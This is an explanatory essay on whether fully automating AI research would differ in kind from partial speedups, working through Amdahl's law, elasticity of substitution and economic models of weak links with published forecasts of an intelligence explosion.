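# Why Full Automation of AI Research Is Treated as Different in Kind from Partial Speedups

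## What is the claim, and who makes it?

AI research is all the work of building better AI systems, including ideas, code, experiments, data, training, evaluation and the decisions made between these steps. People did nearly all of this work for most of the field's history. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build the most advanced models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think readers should take seriously the possibility that AI will do all AI research and development (R&D) within a few years.

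Some strategists, economists and AI researchers hold that a laboratory that fully automated AI research would differ in kind from one whose human researchers merely work faster. They argue that as long as any necessary step has to wait for a human, that step limits the pace of the whole. If people's decisions take up one week of a ten-week project, speeding up the other nine weeks can't bring the project below one week (an instance of Amdahl's law, from computer science). Once no step waits for a human, they argue, that limit is gone, and every improvement in AI also enlarges or improves the workforce that will make the next improvement, whereas a human research staff grows only as fast as someone can train and hire people.

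Better computer chips have long run better chip-design software, which is also a feedback loop, as Chan and colleagues point out. They think AI may differ in how much it would contribute to its successor. Chip-design software still needs an engineer, while an AI system that can do research also does the engineer's work. They estimate that at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The researcher population of the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The estimate relies on the falling price of running AI models, which is partly due to better hardware, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

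### How a laboratory does research

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) gives the fullest account of the daily work of AI research. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI, and their description of the tasks is still useful, though their forecasts are dated.

Suppose a team suspects that a language model would need less computation if each word in a text drew on only some of the earlier words, a design known as sparse attention. Someone first has to decide that the question is worth investigating. Six of the eight interviewees stressed the importance of such choices, although researchers seem to spend little dedicated time on them. The team then has to plan which model to alter, what to compare it with, and what to try first. This planning also takes judgement, but senior researchers sometimes delegate it to junior ones.

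Next, an engineer writes a rough working version of the code, and may later write one that uses less memory and runs on a large system. The code seldom works on the first try. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a method as complex as UL2, a way of training language models. All eight interviewees described engineering and debugging as important and slow.

Running the experiment takes computing power and time. Somebody has to share out the machines, submit the jobs and watch for crashes. One interviewee kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs, whereas people who worked on small experiments barely mentioned this stage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and only a tenth into final training runs.

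After an experiment, the team has to work out whether the change helped or a bug only made it look that way. The laboratory also has to decide which candidate changes will enter the next large training run. Such a run can take three months or more, so a poor decision can waste a lot of time. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) class this sort of prioritising as work for research scientists, along with allocating computing power. In their scheme, engineers write the code, monitor the experiments and build the datasets.

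These steps recur within a project. An odd result halfway through the coding, for example, calls for a guess about the cause and an experiment to check it. The team therefore still needs judgement after it has chosen its question, and a laboratory that automates the engineering but keeps people "for the judgement" may have to wait for them at many points in a single project. Full automation removes those waits, but research is still limited by computing power and the time experiments take to run. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week needs them whether a person or a machine designed it, unless the designer is clever enough to find a test that needs less computing power or time.

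Forecasters often reduce all this to two abilities, software engineering and "research taste", which means judging which experiments are worth running. Owen's interviewees all expected implementation to be automated before forming hypotheses or interpreting results, and coding was indeed automated first. One of them doubted that the work divides so neatly, arguing that in research nobody has done before, writing the code yourself is how you learn what decisions you have made, and you need that knowledge later when something goes wrong. If that is right, the remaining humans lose some of the understanding their judgement depends on when they hand over the engineering. The objection applies less to a laboratory with no human researchers, where the same system could write the code and interpret the result.

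### What the terms mean

Partial automation means AI does or speeds up some research tasks while others still wait for a human. Under full automation, AI does every research task, so no step has to wait for a human. A laboratory where AI does all the coding is still only partly automated if a person picks the experiments.

The phrase "every research task" is imprecise, so two people could agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether it was fully automated. Toner and colleagues call AI research fully automated when AI systems drive the entire process, and they include designing and manufacturing better hardware where it improves AI. Owen leaves chip design out. A working laboratory also needs someone to raise money, buy or rent machines and manage offices, tasks outside the core work of running experiments and training systems.

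Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, define two further terms that writers on the subject often confuse with full automation. Research is *automatable* when AI could autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Research can meet this definition while humans still do the work. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that speeds up even while human labour, computing hardware and all other outside inputs stay fixed. In their models, it happens when a one per cent gain in the efficiency of AI software raises the flow of further gains by more than one per cent.

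A laboratory could have some of these without the others. Its research could be automatable but not automated if it kept its researchers for years after AI could have replaced them, either because organisations change slowly or because a regulator required it to. It might automate everything and see no acceleration if good ideas became harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew, or if the AI researchers had to wait too long for chips. Acceleration could also begin while people still did part of the work, because the test is how strong the feedback is, whether or not any humans remain.

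This last kind of acceleration might be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one component of the software until another component that AI cannot help with accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Progress then stalls. A laboratory could therefore pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration one year and fail it the next.

*Intelligence explosion* has no settled meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for the mathematical case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. An acceleration that soon stopped would meet neither definition.

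The remaining term, *intelligence recursion*, comes from national security. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, used it in "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, repeat the definition: "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". The second half of that phrase expressly excludes partial automation, however extensive. The definition describes only a way of doing research, so the claim that research done this way would produce a sudden leap in capability needs its own argument.

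### A line, a slope, or not much of either

The mathematician I. J. Good made the distinction clearly in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Hendrycks and Khoja are nearly as firm that full automation is the dividing line, though less certain about what follows it. They were answering two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who had questioned whether any state could pull decisively ahead in AI when the United States and China were probably only months apart. They replied that a country which achieved recursion could scale up its research so dramatically that a lead of months would become a leap to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. This reply depends on full automation being different in kind from partial speedups,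 because if it merely continued the earlier trend, the leading country would still be only months ahead.

They support this partly by citing what the AI companies expect. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. They argue that states cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong. This is a fair reason for caution, but it does little to show that the dividing line is at full automation. Amodei refers to AI systems that "help" to make smarter ones, as they already do in AI-assisted research, and Altman's statement is a conditional that begins with "if".

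Cunningham and colleagues treat the move from partial to full automation as a matter of degree. They object to treating full automation as sufficient for acceleration, and cite Good as an example of someone who does. They instead measure how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By their rough calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Since the launch of coding agents, the increase has been about 9 per cent per point, and it has risen recently. The gap between the two figures is weak evidence, because the lower one relies on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up. Even so, the calculation gives no special role to the point at which AI replaces the last human researcher.

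If AI can help with only some parts of research, the shortage of human labour in the other parts weakens the feedback from AI progress to further progress. This makes the gradual view closer to the threshold view than it first appears. If the human steps are very hard to replace or work around, research would speed up only slightly until almost all of them were gone, and an observer would have trouble telling that pattern from a threshold.

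Chan and colleagues stand between the two positions. Chan's many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They describe a gradual process in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks, so that each advance in software speeds up more of the next round of work. But when they calculate whether progress would accelerate, they assume full automation because the equation is simplest in that case. They also list factors that could weaken the effect, including diminishing returns, scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that would still take months. They conclude that the evidence is preliminary and mixed, but consistent with an explosion.

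Others doubt that full automation would change much. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the question in a 2026 report prompted by an open letter. In the letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to pace automated AI development. The institute reads the letter as claiming that the companies are close to full automation. It concludes that there is empirical evidence of rapid movement towards that point, but that it is far less clear how much acceleration would follow. Full automation might only keep the current trend going, since a laboratory could need an automated workforce just to maintain its rate of progress if each further advance takes more effort than the last.

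The workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report produced a wider range of doubts. The report's "fizzle" scenario challenges the second part of the claim: AI takes over more and more of the research, but its discoveries are too small to compound, and capabilities level off. Two other scenarios, both adapted from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, concern whether full automation will arrive at all. In one, AI handles coding and experiments but cannot devise whole research programmes or operate data centres, and those jobs hold back the rest. In the other, automation keeps uncovering new kinds of work that only people can do. Someone who holds either of these views can fully accept the first part of the claim, that the human step caps the pace, and expect that step to remain.

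Some participants accepted that AI might learn to do AI research on its own, but questioned how much this would change other fields. A system trained to excel at AI research might still need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could do much in medicine or manufacturing. In that case, full automation would transform AI companies well before it transformed anything else.

Evidence may not settle these disputes in advance. Toner and colleagues found that both camps could reconcile contrary evidence with their views. People who expected fast progress attributed visible weaknesses in current systems to tooling problems that would soon go away, while people who expected slow progress said each newly automated task had been unusually easy to specify and check.

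States care because a fully automated laboratory might turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive military one before rivals could respond. Chan and colleagues warn that this prospect could tempt those rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose building such threats into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with intelligence recursion as a prime example of what it should deter.

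## How much can AI speed up research while humans still do some of it?

The claim that human steps cap the pace of a partly automated laboratory comes from an argument about computer hardware. By 1967, people had been predicting for over a decade that single-processor computers were near their limit, and that major advances would come from many processors working in parallel. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, disagreed. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions computers ran in everyday use were for "data management housekeeping", and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping seemed to have to happen in sequence, so extra processors couldn't share it. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve it, but almost certainly couldn't cut it by two-thirds.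 On those figures, a parallel computer could run at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one, however many processors it had.

Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Later writers turned its reasoning into the formula known as Amdahl's law, which applies to research projects as well as computers.

### The formula, with an example

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, 20 of which go to human judgement, such as choosing the question, deciding what to try next and interpreting the results. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, that work takes 8 days. The people still need their 20 days, so the cycle now takes 28 days and the laboratory is about 3.6 times as fast as before.

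If AI did its part a thousand times as fast, that part would take about two hours. The cycle would still last slightly over 20 days, so the laboratory would be about 5 times as fast as it was originally. If AI did its part instantly, the speedup would be exactly 5 times.

To put this generally, let p be the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and m the factor by which AI speeds it up. Count the original time as 1. The faster part now takes p/m and the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

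Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/m)

As m grows, p/m shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches its cap of 1 / (1 − p), which is 5 when p is 80 per cent.

The remainder in this derivation can include work that people don't do, such as a training run that nobody can shorten, as well as a researcher's decisions. The "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe stall for the same reason, since the computation that a system's necessary processes require adds up.

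The p in the formula is a share of time, measured before AI arrived. An AI system that writes 80 per cent of a laboratory's code has not necessarily sped up 80 per cent of the laboratory's research, because writing code may have taken only a fraction of the time. Once AI is at work, the human share of the cycle also grows, in the example from 20 per cent to 71 per cent when AI is ten times as fast as people. From that point, even infinitely fast AI could save only the 8 days that the AI's part still takes.

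### What the formula assumes

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of work, steps that can't overlap, and a remainder that runs at its old speed.

Amdahl's limit of five to seven held even if a separate processor did the housekeeping while the others worked on the main problem. Similarly, if people could do all their 20 days of judgement while AI did its part, the cycle would take 20 days instead of 28 with AI ten times as fast, but the cap would still be 5. The laboratory would reach it sooner, once AI was four times as fast as people, and any further speed would add nothing. Real projects fall somewhere between full overlap and none, since nobody can interpret a result before the experiment has finished. Running several projects at once doesn't raise the cap either. A researcher who used to spend 100 days on one project, and now spends 20 on each, can handle five in the same time.

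The mix of work is less likely to stay fixed. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of rapid automation, gives a counterexample, which Steve Newman quotes in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all. The formula then caps the speedup at 2. But if AI chose much better experiments, the laboratory would need fewer of them for each discovery, and progress could more than double. Newman replied that AI research involves many activities, and that skill in one can't make up for slowness in all the others. He also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose good ones.

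Something similar happened in computing. Commenting on a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential share of the work can become negligible when people use parallel machines on larger problems, so that very large numbers of processors then work efficiently.

The human share of the work can also grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude, the company's AI system, writes it. In the 100-day example, five extra days of checking would lengthen the 28-day cycle to 33 days and lower the cap on the speedup from 5 to 4.

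AI could well help people make their own decisions faster, so the remaining work need not run at its old speed. If good summaries halved the 20 days of judgement, the cycle would take 18 days, a speedup of 5.6, which is above the supposed cap. How well research fits the assumptions behind that cap depends mostly on how far plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work.

### The last 1 per cent

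The speedups below follow from the formula. The last column gives the cap, which no increase in AI speed can exceed.

| Share of original time that AI speeds up (p) | AI 10 times as fast (m = 10) | AI 1,000 times as fast (m = 1,000) | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Automating the last 1 per cent of the work matters greatly only if AI is much faster than people. If AI is a thousand times as fast, automating that last part raises the pace of research from 91 to 1,000 times the human pace, an elevenfold gain. If AI is ten times as fast, the pace rises only from 9.2 to 10 times the human pace, which a laboratory might not notice.

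In general, if AI is m times as fast as the people it replaces, and the work people still do took a share h of the original time, then automating that work too multiplies the pace of research by 1 + (m − 1)h. Automating the last 1 per cent therefore at least doubles the pace only if AI is about a hundred times as fast as people or faster.

Forecasters have often assumed lower speeds. *AI 2027* defines a "superhuman coder" partly as a system whose copies each do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* is a thought experiment about a company whose AI researchers each run 50 times as fast as humans. At those speeds, automating the last 1 per cent of the work would raise the pace by 29 or 49 per cent respectively. That would be valuable, but it is hard to call it a difference in kind. Automating the last 10 per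 cent would multiply the pace by about four or six.

These figures may understate m, because a laboratory can also run many copies on the same job. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* comes in 30 times as many copies as the company has research engineers. If the work divided perfectly among them, m would be 900, and automating the last 1 per cent would speed the laboratory up tenfold. If the work hardly divided, m would stay near 30. The importance of the last human steps therefore depends partly on how well the rest of the research splits into parallel pieces.

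By the same formula, a laboratory can become S times as fast only if the work that AI doesn't accelerate takes less than 1/S of the original time. Newman's post lists the speedups that *AI 2027* attaches to its milestones: 5 times for the superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a "superintelligent" one, and 2,000 for AI that far surpasses people at everything. In a 100-day cycle, a 25-fold speedup allows at most 4 days of unaccelerated work, a 250-fold speedup less than ten hours, and a 2,000-fold speedup at most 72 minutes. Newman objected that speedups of this size are possible only if nearly every detail of the process accelerates, whereas Amdahl's law often starts to limit the gains when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

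In the discussion under the post, one of the forecasters explained that the milestones were meant to cover everything researchers and engineers currently do to make AI better at AI research. On that definition, humans would have no remaining work that could slow things down. Newman accepted that his points about Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. His doubts about how soon AI could take on every activity don't depend on that misunderstanding, but they concern when full automation would arrive, not how fast research would go afterwards.

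### A steep slope without a jump

When AI is very fast, its part of the work takes almost no time, so the pace depends almost entirely on how long the human part takes. Halving that time doubles the pace. In the example, the laboratory is about 5 times as fast as it was at the start when the human part takes 20 days, 10 times as fast when it takes 10 days, 20 times at 5 days, and 40 times at 2.5 days.

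The maximum speedup rises more and more steeply as the automated share of the work nears 100 per cent, but the pace doesn't jump at any particular percentage. Going from 80 to 90 per cent raises the maximum from 5 times to 10 times, and going from 98 to 99 per cent raises it from 50 times to 100 times. Near the end, halving the remaining human work less than doubles the pace, because AI's own working time starts to count. If AI is a thousand times as fast as people and people still do 0.1 per cent of the work, each takes about a tenth of a day in a cycle that originally took 100 days. The laboratory is then already 500 times as fast as it was, and automating the last human step only doubles that.

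How hard each halving would be is an empirical question. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives one reason to expect steady progress, at least in reducing the human work of checking. Suppose a person must check often enough that each unsupervised stretch of work has at least an 80 per cent chance of being error-free. If AI gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, the person has to check every 4 steps. At 99 per cent reliability it is every 22 steps, and at 99.9 per cent every 223. Liang cites an observation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that each additional "nine" of reliability takes roughly the same engineering effort. If so, the same amount of effort would cut the number of checks about tenfold each time. Choosing the right question might not get easier in the same way.

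Liang nevertheless claims that there is a sharp transition when the human share of the work reaches zero. In Liang's model, a task is a long series of decisions, and in some of them the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. The share of such decisions corresponds to the part of the work that can't be sped up in Amdahl's law. As long as people have to make any fixed share of the decisions, or check or correct any fixed share of the output, their total effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Human effort stops growing with the task only when all of these shares reach zero.

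The sharp transition Liang predicts is compatible with a smooth rise in pace, because Liang measures how human effort grows as tasks get larger. Suppose a laboratory with very fast AI cuts its human share from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. As Liang predicts, a project twice as large will still take twice as many human hours, but the laboratory will finish every project in about half the time it took before. Liang calls the sharp transition the prediction most likely to be wrong. One high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions, and an AI system that learned during a task might need fewer instructions as it went along.

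The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also produces a smooth rise. Researchers move to whichever tasks AI can't yet do, so the same staff can put more work into each remaining task. Those tasks still set a ceiling on total research, even with unlimited computing power for running AI workers. If no task can substitute for another, the ceiling equals the staff's output divided by the share of tasks that only people can do. This is the same ceiling that Amdahl's law gives, and it doubles whenever the human share halves. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the ceiling is higher. Tadepalli assumes that the human share keeps shrinking as AI improves but never reaches zero, and progress in the model can still accelerate.

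Toner and colleagues' workshop report describes two scenarios that can both obey Amdahl's law. In the "explosion" scenario, AI's boost to research rises from perhaps 20 per cent to 10 times, then 100 and 1,000 times. In the "Amdahl's law model", some jobs stay with people and the pace stays manageable. A tenfold boost requires the work that AI doesn't speed up to take less than 10 per cent of the original research time, and a thousandfold boost requires it to take less than 0.1 per cent. The scenarios differ in whether that work keeps shrinking.

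Nobody has good evidence yet on how large this speedup could be. Chan and colleagues note that no empirical data show which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow research. They cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but that work covers research on hardware as well as software.

Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that were also its share of the time research took before AI, the maximum speedup would be between 11 and 100 times. The company argues that progress would compound even if Claude never learned to choose directions well. Amdahl's law does not support this if the human share stays fixed, because faster AI could not push the speedup past that maximum. To keep accelerating, the laboratory would have to keep reducing the human work in each project.

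### Almost everything

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history by automating all the work behind scientific and technological progress. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he then asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99 per cent of that work. For example, AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory clearance. He accepted that the missing 1 per cent could plausibly hold back progress and lead to "dramatically less growth", so automating "almost everything" could be very different from automating everything. He also worried that experts who forecast when AI would do every task better and more cheaply than humans might have been picturing something slightly weaker, with much smaller effects.

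How disappointing the 99 per cent case is depends on whether the percentage measures time or tasks. If people still do the work that took 1 per cent of the original time, and AI does the rest a thousand times as fast, research goes 91 times as fast, which would be extraordinary by historical standards. If people instead keep 1 per cent of the tasks on a list, those tasks could take far longer than the rest. For example, regulatory clearance is a single task, but if it took up 20 of every 100 days, research could never go more than 5 times as fast.

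Karnofsky thought his argument still held because such extreme automation would not have to cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Each improvement would provide more energy, materials or computing power for the next. Humans could still do a small, limited set of tasks.

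This is a sound use of Amdahl's law, since human work that the loop doesn't depend on can't slow it down. Karnofsky's reply may apply better to AI research than to mines and factories, because AI research is narrower than his list of activities and mostly takes place on computers. But narrowing the list helps only if the remaining activities can run without waiting for anything outside them, and Karnofsky acknowledged that he hadn't shown how each of them could. He expected further work to support his view, partly because many conversations had given him an impression of how well informed the various parties were.

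## Can abundant AI work make up for scarce human work?

Amdahl's law sets a fixed cap on the speedup only if a laboratory keeps doing the same mix of work after AI arrives. A laboratory with plenty of cheap AI work would probably change the mix, using more AI work so that it needed less human work.

Suppose a team is short of good judgement about which experiments to run. Its best researcher picks ideas that succeed one time in 5, but she has time to pick only a few each week. An AI system picks ideas that succeed only one time in 50, but if it can also write, run and score hundreds of experiments a week, the team will get more successes from the AI's choices than from hers.

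This works only if the team can recognise a success with little human work. If each experiment ends in a number, such as a model's error rate on a fixed test, a computer can pick out the one good result from the 49 failures. If a person has to study every result, the team needs 50 readings for each success instead of 5, so the plan increases the human time needed.

Using many AI attempts in place of human judgement is also harder when a project depends on a long chain of choices. Suppose a researcher makes a good choice one time in 5 and an AI one time in 50. If a project needs two good choices in a row, and nobody can tell whether the first was good until the end, the researcher will need about 25 attempts and the AI about 2,500. With three choices, the figures are 125 and 125,000. If each choice could be checked separately, the AI would need only about 100 attempts for the two-choice project.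 All these attempts use computing power, which may be as scarce as judgement.

### Moving people to the work that remains

People can also shift their time to the tasks AI has not taken over. Staff at a laboratory might spend 80 per cent of their time on coding and running experiments, and 20 per cent on judgement. If AI takes over the coding and the experiments, they can spend five times as many hours on judgement.

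The former coders may not judge as well as the people who used to make the decisions. If only a quarter of the freed hours belong to people who judge equally well, the laboratory gets twice as much good judgement instead of five times as much. Five times as many people also can't settle one project's questions in a fifth of the time, although they can run more projects at once.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson made a more general objection to Amdahl's law. He pointed out that people who get a faster computer usually run a larger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem in less time. He therefore asked how long the old computer would have needed for the larger problem. If a machine with 1,000 processors spends 20 per cent of its time on sequential work and 80 per cent on work that all the processors share, a single processor would need 0.2 + 0.8 × 1,000, or about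 800 times as long. Amdahl's law, by contrast, caps the speedup at 5 when sequential work takes up 20 per cent of the original problem.

Researchers who still spent 20 days of each 100-day cycle on judgement, and filled the other 80 with AI work done a thousand times as fast, would get through 800 times as much work by Gustafson's measure, but wouldn't necessarily make 800 times as many discoveries. A finer grid usually makes a simulation more useful, but a team that ran a thousand times as many experiments under the same human direction might learn much less than a thousand times as much.

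### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If AI work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work, a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will use about σ per cent more AI work for each hour of human work. If σ is 2, it uses about 2 per cent more, and AI's share of its spending rises. If σ is 0.5, it uses only about half a per cent more, and AI's share falls.

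When σ stays constant, the total research effort, counted as 1 before AI arrived, is:

Effort = ((1 − p) + p·m^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here p is the share of the original work that AI takes over, and m is the factor by which AI multiplies the amount of that work. The amount of human work on the remaining tasks stays the same.

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. Raising m to the power −1 gives 1/m, and raising the whole bracket to the power −1 gives its reciprocal, so the result is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/m), which is Amdahl's law. As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and the formula becomes (1 − p) + p·m, the sum that Gustafson used. At σ = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as σ approaches 1, the effort approaches m^p.

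The table shows the case in which AI does 80 per cent of the original work and the amount of that work increases 1,000-fold. The last column also multiplies human work on the remaining tasks by five, as if everyone who used to code had moved to those tasks and was equally good at them. All the figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| σ | Effort if human work on the remaining tasks stays the same | Effort if the freed staff move to those tasks |
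|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 73 | 172 |
| 1 | 251 | 347 |
| 2 | 650 | 663 |

Full automation would give an effort of 1,000 in every row. If human work stays the same, automating the last 20 per cent therefore multiplies the effort by 200 when σ is 0.5, by 14 when it is 0.8, and by only about 1.5 when it is 2. How much a laboratory gains by going from partial to full automation depends mostly on σ.

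The match with Amdahl's law at σ = 0.5 can mislead, because the two limits of 5 come from different changes. In the 100-day cycle, AI work doesn't replace any judgement. People who no longer code start the next project sooner, and so do up to five times as much judging in a year. In the formula, people do no more judging than before, and the extra AI work makes up for part of the shortage. A laboratory with both changes could reach 25.

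How much the last 1 per cent of human work matters depends on the same two questions. If AI multiplies the other 99 per cent by 1,000 and human work stays the same, total effort rises 7-fold when σ is 0.3, 91-fold when it is 0.5, and 835-fold when it is 0.8. Full automation would then multiply effort by about a further 139, 11 or 1.2. But if all the freed staff could work on that last 1 per cent, effort would rise more than 600-fold even at σ = 0.3, and full automation would less than double it. So unless σ is close to zero, the last human tasks are decisive only if σ is fairly low and most of the freed researchers could do little to help with them.

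### The economics of weak links

If σ is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that no amount of other work can fully replace it. Economists call such tasks *weak links*.

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines this observation with automation. In its model, machines do the automated tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. As machines multiply, what they produce becomes so cheap that its share of the economy tends to fall. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

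In one example from Aghion and colleagues, the economy automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The human tasks shrink towards zero, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. Growth continues partly because the same number of workers concentrate on ever fewer tasks. By similar reasoning, a laboratory that halved its remaining human work every year might speed up at a steady rate, with no sudden break as it approached full automation. Aghion and colleagues assumed the pace of automation in this example, and they acknowledge that economists don't know enough to say what the real pace would be. They also apply the argument to the production of ideas, where they conclude that essential human tasks can prevent explosive growth.

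Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same kind of formula to a laboratory that divides its budget between people and machines and can change the split as machines improve. Suppose it spends a third of its budget on machines and σ is 0.5. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. A factor of 1.5 would come from the machines' tasks no longer slowing research, and another factor of 1.5 from spending the machine budget on people. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, and the others still needed microscopes or particle accelerators, research would go just 1.44 times as fast.

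The limits on research speed rise quickly once AI also takes over human tasks. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of those tasks, research could go 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 per cent, 225 times as fast.

Benjamin Jones also works out what a tenfold speedup would require. With σ at 0.5, AI has to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60 per cent, machines have to be about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it takes over 80 per cent, they have to be about 10 times as productive. He concludes that a tenfold speedup needs "substantial but not complete automation", so a laboratory could reach that speed before it was fully automated, even with strong bottlenecks.

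Full automation could also achieve surprisingly little. In another of his examples, machines do half of all research tasks for a third of the budget, then take over the other half with the same average advantage over people. Research goes 2.25 times as fast. If the machines had been only just worth using, full automation would bring no gain. Amdahl's law also gives no gain when AI is no faster than people.

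*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper on the US economy by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), gives full automation a larger role. It sets σ at 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise total output by only 18 per cent. The increase would be 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, and output would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

The economists then let automation speed up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. In their fast scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. If automation reaches every task, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5 per cent a year, the economists' figure for how fast people get better at those tasks. In a slower scenario based on past automation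 across the private economy, the two outcomes look the same for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures which was coming.

Benjamin Jones finds that automating half the human tasks may be enough for a large speedup, while Jones and Tonetti find that a few remaining human tasks can prevent explosive growth. These results are compatible, because a laboratory could become ten times as fast while humans still do many tasks, yet be unable to keep accelerating forever. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth is explosive in some versions of this case but not in others, so even in their framework an explosion doesn't always require machines to take over the last task.

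In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers can do the algebra behind a statistical analysis very quickly, but people still have to decide which analysis to run and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of such links are gone.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Charles Jones. Its forecast is higher because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes.

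Jones and Tonetti's model also keeps the list of tasks fixed. They allow for new ways of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox, but every task in the model is something people have always needed to do. But a laboratory can sometimes drop a task altogether. For example, if people have to grade an AI model's answers, researchers might choose problems that a computer can grade instead.

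New tools can also create work for people. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's discussion of particle physics, where computers transformed some important tasks but people still do a large share of them.

### What the estimates of σ are based on

The most direct evidence about research comes from earlier work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones on hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that they estimated σ to be below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median field, which is the value that reproduces Amdahl's law. But the estimates rely on differences between the people in research teams, so they measure how well a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. A thousand AI researchers might make up for a missing human researcher much better or much worse than that.

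Benjamin Jones also says that working through the algebra of one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. He takes this as a strong sign that σ is low. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rate of advance also depends on how much of economists' work was calculation to begin with. If calculation had been a twentieth of their work and σ were 1, making calculation a million times as productive would only double their research effort.

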